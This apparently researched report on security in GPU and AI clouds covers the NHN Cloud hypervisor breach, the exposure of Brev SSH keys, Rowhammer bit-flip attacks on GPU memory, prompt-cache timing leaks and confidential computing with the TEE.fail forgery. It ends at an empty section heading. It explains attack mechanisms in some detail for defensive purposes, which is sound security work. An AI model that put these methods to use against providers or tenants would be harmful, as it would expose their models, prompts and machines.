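A few weeks after PwnEscape, which came from a researcher, attackers reached the hypervisors of a working AI cloud at NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest providers. 이 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”*, quotes the company's notice. The first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, when the attacker entered a container in the Gwangju data centre through a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver, the software that lets an operating system control the chip. NHN Cloud later found signs that some customers' virtual machines on an affected hypervisor had communicated with outside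 systems.

The site is South Korea's National AI Data Center, which serves around 200 institutions and companies (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*). NHN Cloud has confirmed no leak of personal information, but Faisal reports that the company also said the content of services on the affected servers had been exposed.

Nobody has explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) notes that a driver has high privileges on its host, so a driver flaw is a plausible way out of a container, but stresses that this is only an interpretation of the incident. The attacker may instead have used stolen credentials, since someone with an administrator's access would not have needed a flaw in the hypervisor. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026)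 reports that NHN Cloud shut off access to a compromised management tool and withdrew privileges it believed had leaked.

NHN Cloud has not named the driver flaw either. NVIDIA had published five serious ones on 30 September. If the attacker used one of those, NHN Cloud had 60 days to install the fix, and other providers need to update faster. If the flaw was new, there was no fix to install, and providers need another barrier behind the driver.

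Afterwards, NHN Cloud's customers could only check their records for two internet addresses the company gave them and claim compensation. Limiting their machines beforehand to a few known addresses would have made it harder for malware to send data out, though someone who controls the hypervisor may be able to get around limits set inside a virtual machine.

### A broker with keys to its customers' machines

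All of these barriers are designed to stop an intruder who has to break through. Brev, NVIDIA's cloud platform for developers, sets up SSH keys on its customers' machines. SSH is the usual way to log in to a remote computer, and anyone with the right key can log in without a password. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorised activity on the platform from 4 to 20 October 2026 that may have exposed those keys.

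A login with a stolen key is indistinguishable from a normal one on the customer's machine, so strong isolation between tenants and a fully updated operating system don't stop it. The weak point was the company between the customer and the machine, because it kept many customers' keys in one place, much as a LiteLLM gateway keeps a firm's keys to all its model providers.

NVIDIA replaced the keys on its customers' machines and found no evidence that anyone had misused them. It could replace them quickly because it had access to all of those machines, but that access also made the breach dangerous. HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how the intruder got in or how many customers the breach affected. It also cites a count by Wiz of nine AI platforms that attackers hit in October.

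A broker can reduce the danger by issuing keys that expire after each session, so that few stolen keys still work. Customers can accept logins only from their own network, or remove the broker's key once the machine is running if they don't need the broker's tools. A firm can copy either setting to every machine it rents. SemiAnalysis found a similar concentration of access inside the cluster with the broken InfiniBand network, where one of the provider's keys gave administrator rights on every machine.

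### Who looks for the faults

SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found and gave them 90 days to fix it, and none took longer. The testers either confirmed each fix themselves or received written confirmation from the provider, which is weaker evidence. The provider whose systems exposed the intelligence agency's data fixed the problem within a week.

Other providers were slow or hostile, and SemiAnalysis then informed their customers, prospective customers and investors. After an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing staff twice asked the firm to remove or soften a sentence about visible machines. The firm refused but corrected the month of the test. Few researchers could apply such pressure. An ordinary tenant reporting the same fault would have no rating to withhold, and might have broken the terms of service by looking for it.

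A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws, which gives outsiders permission and a reason to look for them. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious flaws in their clouds. Among the newer GPU clouds, Nanos and colleagues know of only one paid programme, run by Together through the bounty company HackerOne. The others offer at most a contact address.

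Vercel's bounty challenge uncovered a flaw in software that most of the industry uses, before any known attack. Most GPU clouds in the SemiAnalysis tests had simpler problems, which would be expensive to find through a bounty. They would gain more by automatically comparing their software with published security notices and regularly checking whether two test accounts can reach each other. SemiAnalysis also advises providers to join NVIDIA's programme for advance notice of flaws, so that they have fixes ready when the flaws become public.

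### What a customer can choose

Customers have some choice about how much they share with other tenants. *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds* (Gladney, 2026) describes providers that rent out dedicated virtual machines, bare metal (whole physical machines without a hypervisor) or serverless computing, in which the provider decides where the customer's program runs. Serverless platforms often use containers, sometimes each inside its own virtual machine.

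| | Shared containers | Virtual machines | Dedicated bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main barrier to other tenants | Host's kernel and container software | Hypervisor and parts of the host's kernel | Separate machines; shared networks and storage remain |
| Cost for a small job | Lowest | Somewhat higher | Highest, because the customer rents a whole machine |
| Customer updates | Its own container image | Its operating system and the software on it | Operating system, GPU driver and container software |
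| Provider updates | Everything below the image | Hypervisor, host and firmware | Firmware, network cards and switches |

On a managed cluster, the provider takes over some of the updates in the customer's row, and the contract should list which ones.

The price difference depends mostly on the size of the job. A server for AI work usually holds eight GPUs, so a firm that needs only one GPU would pay for about eight times as much hardware on bare metal. A lab that fills hundreds of machines has almost no unused hardware when it doesn't share them. Nanos and colleagues report that the leading AI labs rent bare metal and generally give the provider read-only access to their systems. These labs also have staff to do the extra updates.

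On bare metal, a neighbour cannot get in through a container escape or a hypervisor flaw, and data cannot leak through a shared chip. Bare metal does not help with a visible InfiniBand network, a monitoring key with too many permissions or a network card that the previous tenant altered, and it gives the tenant more control over the card than the other two options do. A provider that offers it has to secure the network, monitoring keys and network cards just as carefully.

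A small firm may be less safe on bare metal if none of its staff install driver updates. For ordinary work, it would usually do better with virtual machines from a provider that can say how quickly it updates its hosts. Shared containers are reasonable for public data and short experiments if they hold no credentials for anything more valuable. Before signing, the firm can ask whether other customers will use the same machines, and what else would separate the customers if the container software failed.

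## What leaks between customers who share a chip or a model server

Most of the faults in the GPU cloud tests were wrong settings or missing updates. Other leaks can remain even when a provider has set everything up as intended, because customers still share memory chips or an inference server. Researchers have shown that a program can damage another customer's data in the same memory, and that the speed of a model's reply can reveal what someone else has sent.

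### How reading memory can change it

A GPU's memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Each opening slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. This normally does no harm, because the memory refreshes every row dozens of times a second. But if a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this Rowhammer. The program never accesses the data it damages, so the rules that stop it from writing to another customer's memory don't prevent this.

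Memory makers added a defence that detects rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows at once, so attackers get around it by also opening many decoy rows.

Attacks on ordinary computer memory are more than ten years old. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a common graphics memory. The A6000 is a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. The attack targeted four sections of the memory and flipped eight bits.

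Even one flipped bit can ruin a model. Researchers attacked five image-recognition models whose weights were 16-bit numbers. Some of those bits form an exponent, which sets how large the number is. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies a weight by 65,536. One such flip cut the accuracy of a model called ResNet50 from 80% to less than 0.1%, while flips in less important bits changed almost nothing. The attacker could not choose which weight to hit but could keep trying, and eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

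The attack worked only if the attacker and victim took turns on one GPU while both kept data in its memory, and if the software managing that memory immediately gave the victim space that the attacker had released. Error-correcting code (ECC) also had to be off. ECC stores check bits with the data, and on the A6000 it can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two.

Turning on ECC stopped GPUHammer, and NVIDIA recommended doing so in July 2025. The advice covered the A100, H100 and B200 data-centre chips, among others, according to ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps*, although the experiment had produced no bit flips on an A100. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed AI programs by 3 to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on the same weakness, reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and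 A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### Beating error correction

In spring 2026, three papers described attacks that used flipped bits to take control of a whole machine. The researchers corrupted the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use. A program that can rewrite those records can read other programs' data as well as damage it. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes attacks that took over the host computer if its IOMMU was off, which is the default on many machines. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. One of the three attacks, GPUBreach, worked even with the IOMMU on, but all three needed ECC to be off.

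*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that condition in August. Earlier attacks opened the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target, which cause the bit flips, and on the A6000 it flipped 57,247 bits, compared with 22 using the GPUHammer method. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block, which is more than ECC can repair.

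The researchers attacked four sections of an A6000's memory for about a day each with ECC on. The card detected 94 errors that it could not repair. In another case, three bits flipped together, and ECC changed the data to a different wrong value without stopping the program. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the attack beat ECC on four types of card, but the researchers tested it against ECC only on the A6000. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on.

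Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour. If each repair took 18 minutes, the card would be out of service 23% of the time. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a rate of one every two hours, based on a single section of the memory. After nine such errors in one section, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective. A tenant could therefore make a provider replace working hardware.

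With ECC on, the researchers also gained administrator rights on the host. The silent three-bit error allowed this even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors allowed it only with the IOMMU off, because the card kept running for about ten milliseconds after detecting one. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

The paper calls ECC "easily bypassed", which is too strong. With ECC off, finding the bits and taking over the same card took 1.1 minutes in total, so ECC made the attack about 5,000 times slower. It also gives the provider four days to notice an unusual number of corrected errors. The takeover with both protections on depends on one silent error on one card, so it may be much harder or easier on another A6000.

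### Which GPUs are at risk

The most expensive data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of each other, instead of GDDR6.

| GPU | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 114,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off; crashes and host takeover with ECC on |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | 378,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off; not tested with ECC on |
| RTX A4500 and A4000 | GDDR6 | 73,000 to 75,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off; not tested with ECC on |
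| A10, L4, L40 and newer RTX workstation cards | GDDR6 | No flips |
| A30 | HBM | No flips |
| A100 | HBM | No flips with the weaker 2025 method |
| H100 | HBM | Not tested in either experiment |

A negative result covers only the methods the researchers tried. They tested one gigabyte of memory on each card in the A10 and A30 rows, and the A6000 looked far safer in 2025 than it did a year later. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the H100 is not affected because its memory chips contain their own error correction. Lin and colleagues wrote more cautiously in their first paper that such correction makes attacks harder but not impossible. Error correction can also hide single bit flips from people looking for them. The GPUThor team argues that a three-bit error would get past the A100's error correction too, but nobody has reported producing one there.

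### What providers can do about memory attacks

In August, NVIDIA advised providers to turn on ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which customers share a GPU, according to a summary by OSG (2026), whose members share computers for research. NVIDIA recommends data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips. A complete fix needs stronger error correction or better defences built into new memory, so a provider that owns A6000s has to manage the risk until it replaces them.

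Monitoring takes little work per card because software can collect the error counts. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent three-bit error does not trigger the repair that follows a detected one. An alarm should therefore respond to a sudden rise in corrected errors while the counter is still reliable.

Separating customers' memory protects their data more directly. Some NVIDIA GPUs can divide their memory so that customers never use the same section of a chip. Lin and colleagues expected this to block their attack on another customer's model, but did not test it. Giving each customer a whole card also separates their memory, but The Next Web points out that this conflicts with the business of renting out shared GPU time by the hour.

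Giving each customer a whole card does not protect against a takeover of the host if only containers separate the server's users. Putting each customer in a separate virtual machine adds another barrier, if the IOMMU confines each card to its own virtual machine's memory.

### How a fast reply can reveal a prompt

Customers of a hosted model can measure how long it takes to answer, even though they can't mount a Rowhammer attack on the GPU memory because they don't run their own code on the GPUs.

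A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words and are unrelated to access tokens. Before answering, the inference server has to calculate intermediate values for every token in the prompt. Many servers keep these values in a prompt cache. When another prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses the stored values and starts answering sooner. Only the opening has to match, because in a chat model the values for each token do not depend on the tokens after it.

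If all customers share one cache, any of them can test a guess about what another customer has sent. An attacker sends the guessed text and times the reply. An unusually quick start suggests that somebody else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such sharing at 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account. From a second account, they then sent prompts that matched the first 95% of those letters, and compared the reply times with the times for entirely new letters. Nobody else would have sent the same random text, so consistently faster replies had to come from a shared cache. They counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

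Researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their users. Those seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, which both did so for a model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared a cache only within each customer organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported their findings, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, so the results are a poor guide to what these companies do now.

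Customers can use two accounts to check whether a provider shares a cache between customers. A full test used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 at 2024 prices for small models. At most of the providers that shared a cache, sending each prompt once from the first account was enough to detect it. This reduces the total to about 4 million tokens and the cost to less than a dollar.

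A timing attack reveals little, because it can only confirm a guess. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time and failed, because they could not reliably detect a single additional matching token. They also could not simply repeat a measurement, since the first try put their own guess in the cache. The timing attack worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but was little better than chance for very short ones.

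The researchers consider standard forms more exposed, because an attacker may know everything in them except a few personal details. Customers can reduce this risk by putting private details after the standard text. A right guess and a wrong one then match for almost the same length, so the difference in speed is too small to measure reliably.

### What separate caches cost

Giving each user a separate cache eliminates this leak between users. Suppose 100 users share the same 2,000-token opening, such as the standing instructions of a popular application. A shared cache computes those tokens once, while separate caches compute them 100 times, adding 198,000 tokens. At the 2024 prices in the audit, $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens, the extra tokens would cost between one and five cents.

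If every tenant were active all day and each cache expired and had to be rebuilt every five minutes, the extra cost would be $3 to $14 a day, or at most 14 cents per tenant. These prices are for small models, and larger ones cost more.

The relative cost depends on how often each tenant uses its cache before the cache expires. The table assumes every prompt consists of the 2,000-token opening and 500 tokens of the tenant's own text.

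| Prompts per tenant before the cache expires | Tokens computed with a shared cache | With separate caches | With no cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 502,000 | 700,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 100 | 5,002,000 | 5,200,000 | 25,000,000 |

Separate caches keep nearly all of the savings when tenants are busy, requiring 4% more computation than a shared cache. They save nothing when each tenant sends a single prompt, and the provider then does almost five times as much computation as with a shared cache.

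Separate caches also cost more when tenants' prompts share a long opening. If the 100 tenants all began with the same 100,000-token manual, separate caches would require computing an extra 9.9 million tokens at each rebuild. With a rebuild every five minutes, the extra tokens would cost about $140 to $710 a day. Gu and colleagues think different users rarely send long identical openings, which is plausible for text that people write themselves but less so for applications that add the same instructions to every prompt.

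Memory can be a bigger problem than computation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that several providers in the audit offered, needs about 128 kilobytes of cache per token at 16-bit precision. One cached copy of the 2,000-token opening therefore takes about 0.26 gigabytes, and 100 copies take 26 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an A6000. A server without that much room has to discard caches early and recompute them, or move them to cheaper storage. DeepSeek gives each user a separate cache and keeps the caches on disk.

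For a popular application, the provider could share the cached values for the public instructions and cache the text after them separately for each customer. A fast reply would then reveal only that somebody else uses the application. The developer would have to mark where the public text ends, and a mark placed too late would expose private text again. Providers can also delay replies that use the cache so that they take as long as replies that don't. This still saves computation, but customers no longer get faster replies.

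### How these leaks compare with ordinary mistakes

An attacker who wants another tenant's data usually has easier options, such as the outdated software and overly broad keys that SemiAnalysis found. GPUThor needs a particular kind of card and, if ECC is on, about four days of preparation. The researchers ran all their attacks on machines they owned or virtual machines they had rented.

A provider with two-year-old software on a shared cluster should therefore update it before addressing rare three-bit errors, but it can turn on ECC and the IOMMU during the same maintenance. Leaving ECC off on an A6000 is itself an unsafe setting, since it lets an attacker take over the card's host in about a minute. The Next Web reported that the researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November, which would reduce the skill an attacker needs.

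The priority also depends on what the customer rents. A lab that rents whole servers with H100s has little reason to spend time on Rowhammer now. A small firm that shares an A6000 with strangers has good reason to ask whether ECC is on, and to move to its own card if the provider cannot say. A customer of a hosted model faces a smaller risk from timing. The provider can usually remove that risk with little downside, so it rarely has a good reason to share caches of private prompts between organisations.

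## Keeping rented hardware from reading the model it runs

Renting a whole server removes other tenants from the chip, but the cloud provider still operates the machine and can normally read its memory. Encryption protects files on a disk and data crossing a network, but a program has to decrypt them before using them. Anyone who controls the host can then copy the model's weights and the users' prompts. Confidential computing uses hardware designed to prevent this, so that customers can rent a machine without trusting the company that runs it.

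The hardware provides a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Intel's SGX protects single programs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, so customers can run ordinary software in it. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its H100 chip.

Some cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, so they need no special hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of these methods at 100 to 10,000 times, which makes them far too slow for a chatbot. It also cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% said they were testing it.

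### One request, step by step

Suppose a firm wants to run a secret model on a rented GPU. Before it sends anything valuable, it uses remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on the software it is running and a distant party checks that report. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe the whole process for Intel processors and NVIDIA's H200 GPUs:

1. The firm encrypts the weights and gives the cloud provider only the encrypted copy. The key stays in a key service, which runs in a trusted execution environment of its own so that the firm can check it too.
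2. The provider starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and records a measurement (a hash) of the first software to run. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains that further measurements follow as the rest of the system starts.
3. The processor's protected signing software signs a report of these measurements. Its signing key has a certificate that leads back to Intel.
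4. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report that includes the number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The software checks the GPU's signature, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificates, and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.
6. The key service checks the reports from both chips against the firm's policy. It then checks a measurement of the program that runs the model and releases the key to that program.
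7. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads them onto the GPU over an encrypted connection. Users' prompts arrive encrypted, and the answers leave encrypted.

The provider's software still starts the virtual machine, stores its files and carries its network traffic, but it handles only encrypted data. Steps 2 to 6 happen when a machine starts. Only the handling of prompts and answers repeats for each request.

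The checks run automatically, so staff have little more to do for a thousand machines than for one. Updates take more work because a new kernel, GPU driver or inference server changes the measurements, and someone has to approve the new values before the key service will accept them. Slow approval therefore delays security fixes.

### What the customer still has to trust

| Still trusted | What could go wrong |
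|---|---|
| Chip makers | Someone who obtains their signing keys can produce false reports |
| Firmware, the software built into the chips | A flaw can expose the protected memory |
| Software inside the virtual machine | It can leak data that it has legitimately decrypted |
| Whoever checks the reports and releases the keys | They can release a key to an unprotected machine |

The last row matters because the cloud provider may offer to do the checking itself, and a customer who accepts is trusting the provider again. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, is providing attestation independent of Google's.

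The threat from cluster administrators is easier to overlook. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a running container, even when the container is in a confidential virtual machine. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the administrator enters through the protected system's own controls. The researchers therefore release keys only to the measured application and turn off the features that would let someone copy its memory. In their tests, this extra protection did not measurably affect speed.

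Confidential computing does not keep a service running, since the provider can switch the machine off. It also does not make the software inside safe. If the firm had installed the malicious LiteLLM release in its virtual machine and approved the resulting measurement, the attestation would have succeeded and the malware would have run inside the protected area. Nor does confidential computing stop customers from copying a model's abilities through its answers.

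These defences only partly cover side channels, which reveal secrets through timing or patterns of memory use. Schambach and colleagues do not require their design to withstand side-channel attacks, although their software reduces some of them. NVIDIA restricts precise timers and performance recording in confidential mode to limit such leaks, but this makes it harder for engineers to find out why a protected model is slow.

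### What the protection costs

Schambach and colleagues measured how much protection slows an H200 running the small model Llama 3.1 8B. When the server handled one request at a time, protection made the wait between tokens 74% longer. With 64 requests at once, the wait was 35% longer, so the same GPU produced about a quarter fewer tokens per second.

The performance overhead can be much lower on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each test with and without protection on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs, and the same disks. They work at Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in low figures, but they also published the high ones. They did not test whether the protection holds, or measure how long attestation and start-up take.

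| Task | Model | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34 to 39% fewer tokens per second |
| Answering, standard software | Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | 1 | 2 to 3% fewer |
| Answering, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | About 1% fewer, 6.5% at worst |
| Answering, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 4 | 1.5% fewer |
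| Answering, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 8 | About 3% fewer |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | Two models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11 to 13% more time |

To do the work of 100 unprotected GPUs, a firm would need about 103 protected ones if protection reduced each GPU's throughput by 3%, or 164 if it reduced throughput by 39%.

The protection barely slows the GPU's calculations. On a single GPU, most of the delay comes from communication with the processor, which sends the GPU a stream of small commands. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In a test with a model of 9 billion parameters, the inference server sent about 185 commands for every step, and each step produced one token for each of eight users. Encryption should therefore add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.5 to 6.8.

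Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of commands and sending it as a single command. In an artificial test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times.

The 34 to 39% loss for Qwen3-8B had a related cause. The server normally copies each finished token from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode the server had to wait for each copy to finish, which left the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker and reduced the loss on a single GPU to about 1%, but standard inference servers did not yet include this change in June 2026.

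A second cost appears when a model is spread over several GPUs, because the connections between them are encrypted too. If T is the normal time for one step, f is the fixed delay that protection adds to each step, s is the share of the step that the GPUs spend exchanging data, and r is the proportion by which encryption slows that exchange, the extra time as a share of T is roughly

f/T + s·r.

Larger models usually have longer steps, so a fixed delay slows them proportionally less. A delay of 2.3 milliseconds adds about 50% to a step of 4.5 milliseconds but only 5% to one of 45 milliseconds. Serving more users at once has the same effect.

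The second term does not shrink just because the model is larger, and larger models are more likely to need several GPUs. On the B200s, encryption slowed the connections between GPUs by 10 to 18%. In one set of tests, MiniMax's GPUs had to combine their results at every layer, and the overhead rose from 9% for prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for prompts of 32,000. For a model with 397 billion parameters, split in a way that avoids much of this exchange, the overhead fell from 11% to 2% as prompts grew longer. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but both trends fit the explanation.

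Protection also adds proportionally more overhead to short answers, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt. With MiniMax on eight GPUs, the overhead was 14% for 256-token answers and only a few per cent for 2,048-token answers.

The benchmark leaves out models that need several servers. Confidential mode stops network cards from writing directly into GPU memory, so data has to pass through the CPU, and the study did not measure how much this detour slows them. Confidential mode also makes models slower to load. At the measured speeds, filling one B200's memory would take about 52 seconds instead of 4. This delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it does for a service that starts extra machines whenever demand rises.

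### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used this approach since 2024, in a system called Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The system first ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, which NVIDIA identifies as Blackwell chips. In July, InfoQ described the Google deployment as a preview, with Apple's own servers still in use alongside it.

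Under Apple's rules, a server must keep no user data after answering a request, no administrator may have special access to a running server, and an attacker must not be able to direct a chosen person's requests to a particular machine. Apple also promises that outsiders can verify that its servers follow these rules.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, traced how a device sends a request. The device first shows Apple that it may use the service and receives tokens, signed in a way that should keep Apple from linking them to the user's account. Before sending a request, it checks the server's attestation and looks for the software's measurement in a public log that Apple can add to but not delete from. It then encrypts the request for the server and sends it through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from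 the server and cannot read the request.

On Google Cloud, Apple treats all the software beneath the confidential virtual machine as part of what users have to trust, so that software must also be open to inspection. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Apple and Google built open-source host software to allow this. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so a key stolen from one supplier should not be enough to fake it. Apple alone approves the software, so users have to trust Google much less than usual but still have to trust Apple.

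### How outsiders have tested Apple's claims

Apple publishes the programs its servers run and lets researchers start a copy of a server on their own Mac in a virtual research environment. It also pays for reports of flaws and commissions an audit. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young reports on Apple's statement about its controls over the system that sets up the servers, for the year to April 2026.

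Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices do use the published protocol and that answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests. However, "one-time" tokens worked for between two and five requests. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code, so reading the code was evidently not enough to know what the servers did. An attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token to exploit the missing check. Outsiders also cannot compile the source and compare the result with Apple's programs, because Apple's builds are not reproducible. The researchers finished these tests before the expansion to Google Cloud.

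Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how its researcher Drinor used the research environment to find CVE-2026-20685, a serious flaw in the program that sets up a server as it starts. The flaw let an attacker write files with the highest privileges, and Drinor used it to send a test server's operating data to an outside machine. One function that should have checked the configuration was empty in the published source code. Apple paid a $150,000 reward. Attestation would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in Apple's own approved software.

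Attestation can also approve software that deliberately misuses data. For *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026), Husain and Nguyen built a simplified model of an Apple service that processes photographs to prove they are genuine, then ran two programs from the approved list. For all 27 test photographs, the programs passed the same checks and returned identical pictures, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data computed from each photograph. The researchers could use that data to reconstruct a small version of the picture almost perfectly.

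The experiment did not involve Apple's servers, and it assumes that whoever approves the software also approves the dishonest program, so it isn't evidence that Apple keeps photographs. Apple's public log would make such a program riskier to use because anyone could examine it later, but someone would have to take the program apart and notice the extra step.

### How TEE.fail produced false reports

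In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the signed reports. The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. They place a small device between a memory module and its slot and record the encrypted data that passes through.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier study of older memory put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives the time needed as about 15 minutes.

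The attack exploits deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer cannot read the text directly but can see when a value repeats and match it with the encrypted form of a known value. On a fully updated Intel server, the researchers used this method to recover the key that certifies the machine's reports.

With that key, they could sign any report they liked, on any computer. The forum post describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers also presented an NVIDIA GPU's genuine report from a different computer as their own. They could then run AI software without protection while the customer's checks showed a protected processor and GPU. They extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

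A key stolen from one machine also endangers customers who use other machines. If a customer accepts reports from any genuine Intel machine, an attacker can buy one, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a protected server elsewhere. The customer's security then depends on the least guarded machine that its policy accepts.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) replied that the technology is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and announced no fix. Both companies had already excluded such attacks in earlier technical papers. Some of their customers had nevertheless built services that anyone could join with their own machine, where the protection was supposed to restrain the person holding the hardware.

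There is no fix partly because such attacks are outside the threat model, but also because the weakness is in the chips, as with Rowhammer on GPUs. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change its memory encryption. Firmware can be updated, and in December 2025 AMD released updates against the attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack also needs physical access and is out of scope.

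Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers used encryption that varied with every write, which resists this kind of attack. It protected up to 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version had to handle a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel discontinued the older version partly because it was slow, and describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

### Checking where the machine is

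Since no fix is coming soon, defenders have started to check who holds the machine as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing either proof that a server is in a secure cloud or lists of individual processors they know to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse machines, which would give customers someone to hold to account. Apple's ledger of Google hardware has a similar effect, because a report signed with a key from an unlisted machine should fail even if the signature is valid.

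Intel (2025) likewise advises customers to check how well a platform is physically protected, and says that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Large clouds already automate similar lists, but somebody has to add every new server and remove every one that is sold or sent for repair. A customer who rents from many small providers has to judge each provider's physical security and staff, which takes far more work.

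These lists protect against strangers who use their own machines, but not against the listed provider's technicians, who could attach the device to an approved server. Confidential computing is a good defence against administrators who work remotely, and against an outsider who has taken over the hypervisor, as happened at NHN Cloud. It gives customers little protection against data centre staff who can open the server, take over its operating system and work undisturbed. Few employees of a large cloud provider can do all of that, and the provider can log every visit and require two people to be present.

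A firm that trusts a large provider's physical security but worries about stolen administrator passwords can get useful extra protection for a few per cent of its computing capacity. It should keep the key service outside the provider's control and set it to accept only the provider's listed machines. A firm that believes the provider itself might want its model should not put the weights there, because it cannot take back a copied model.

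## Model servers left open to the internet, and the race to patch them

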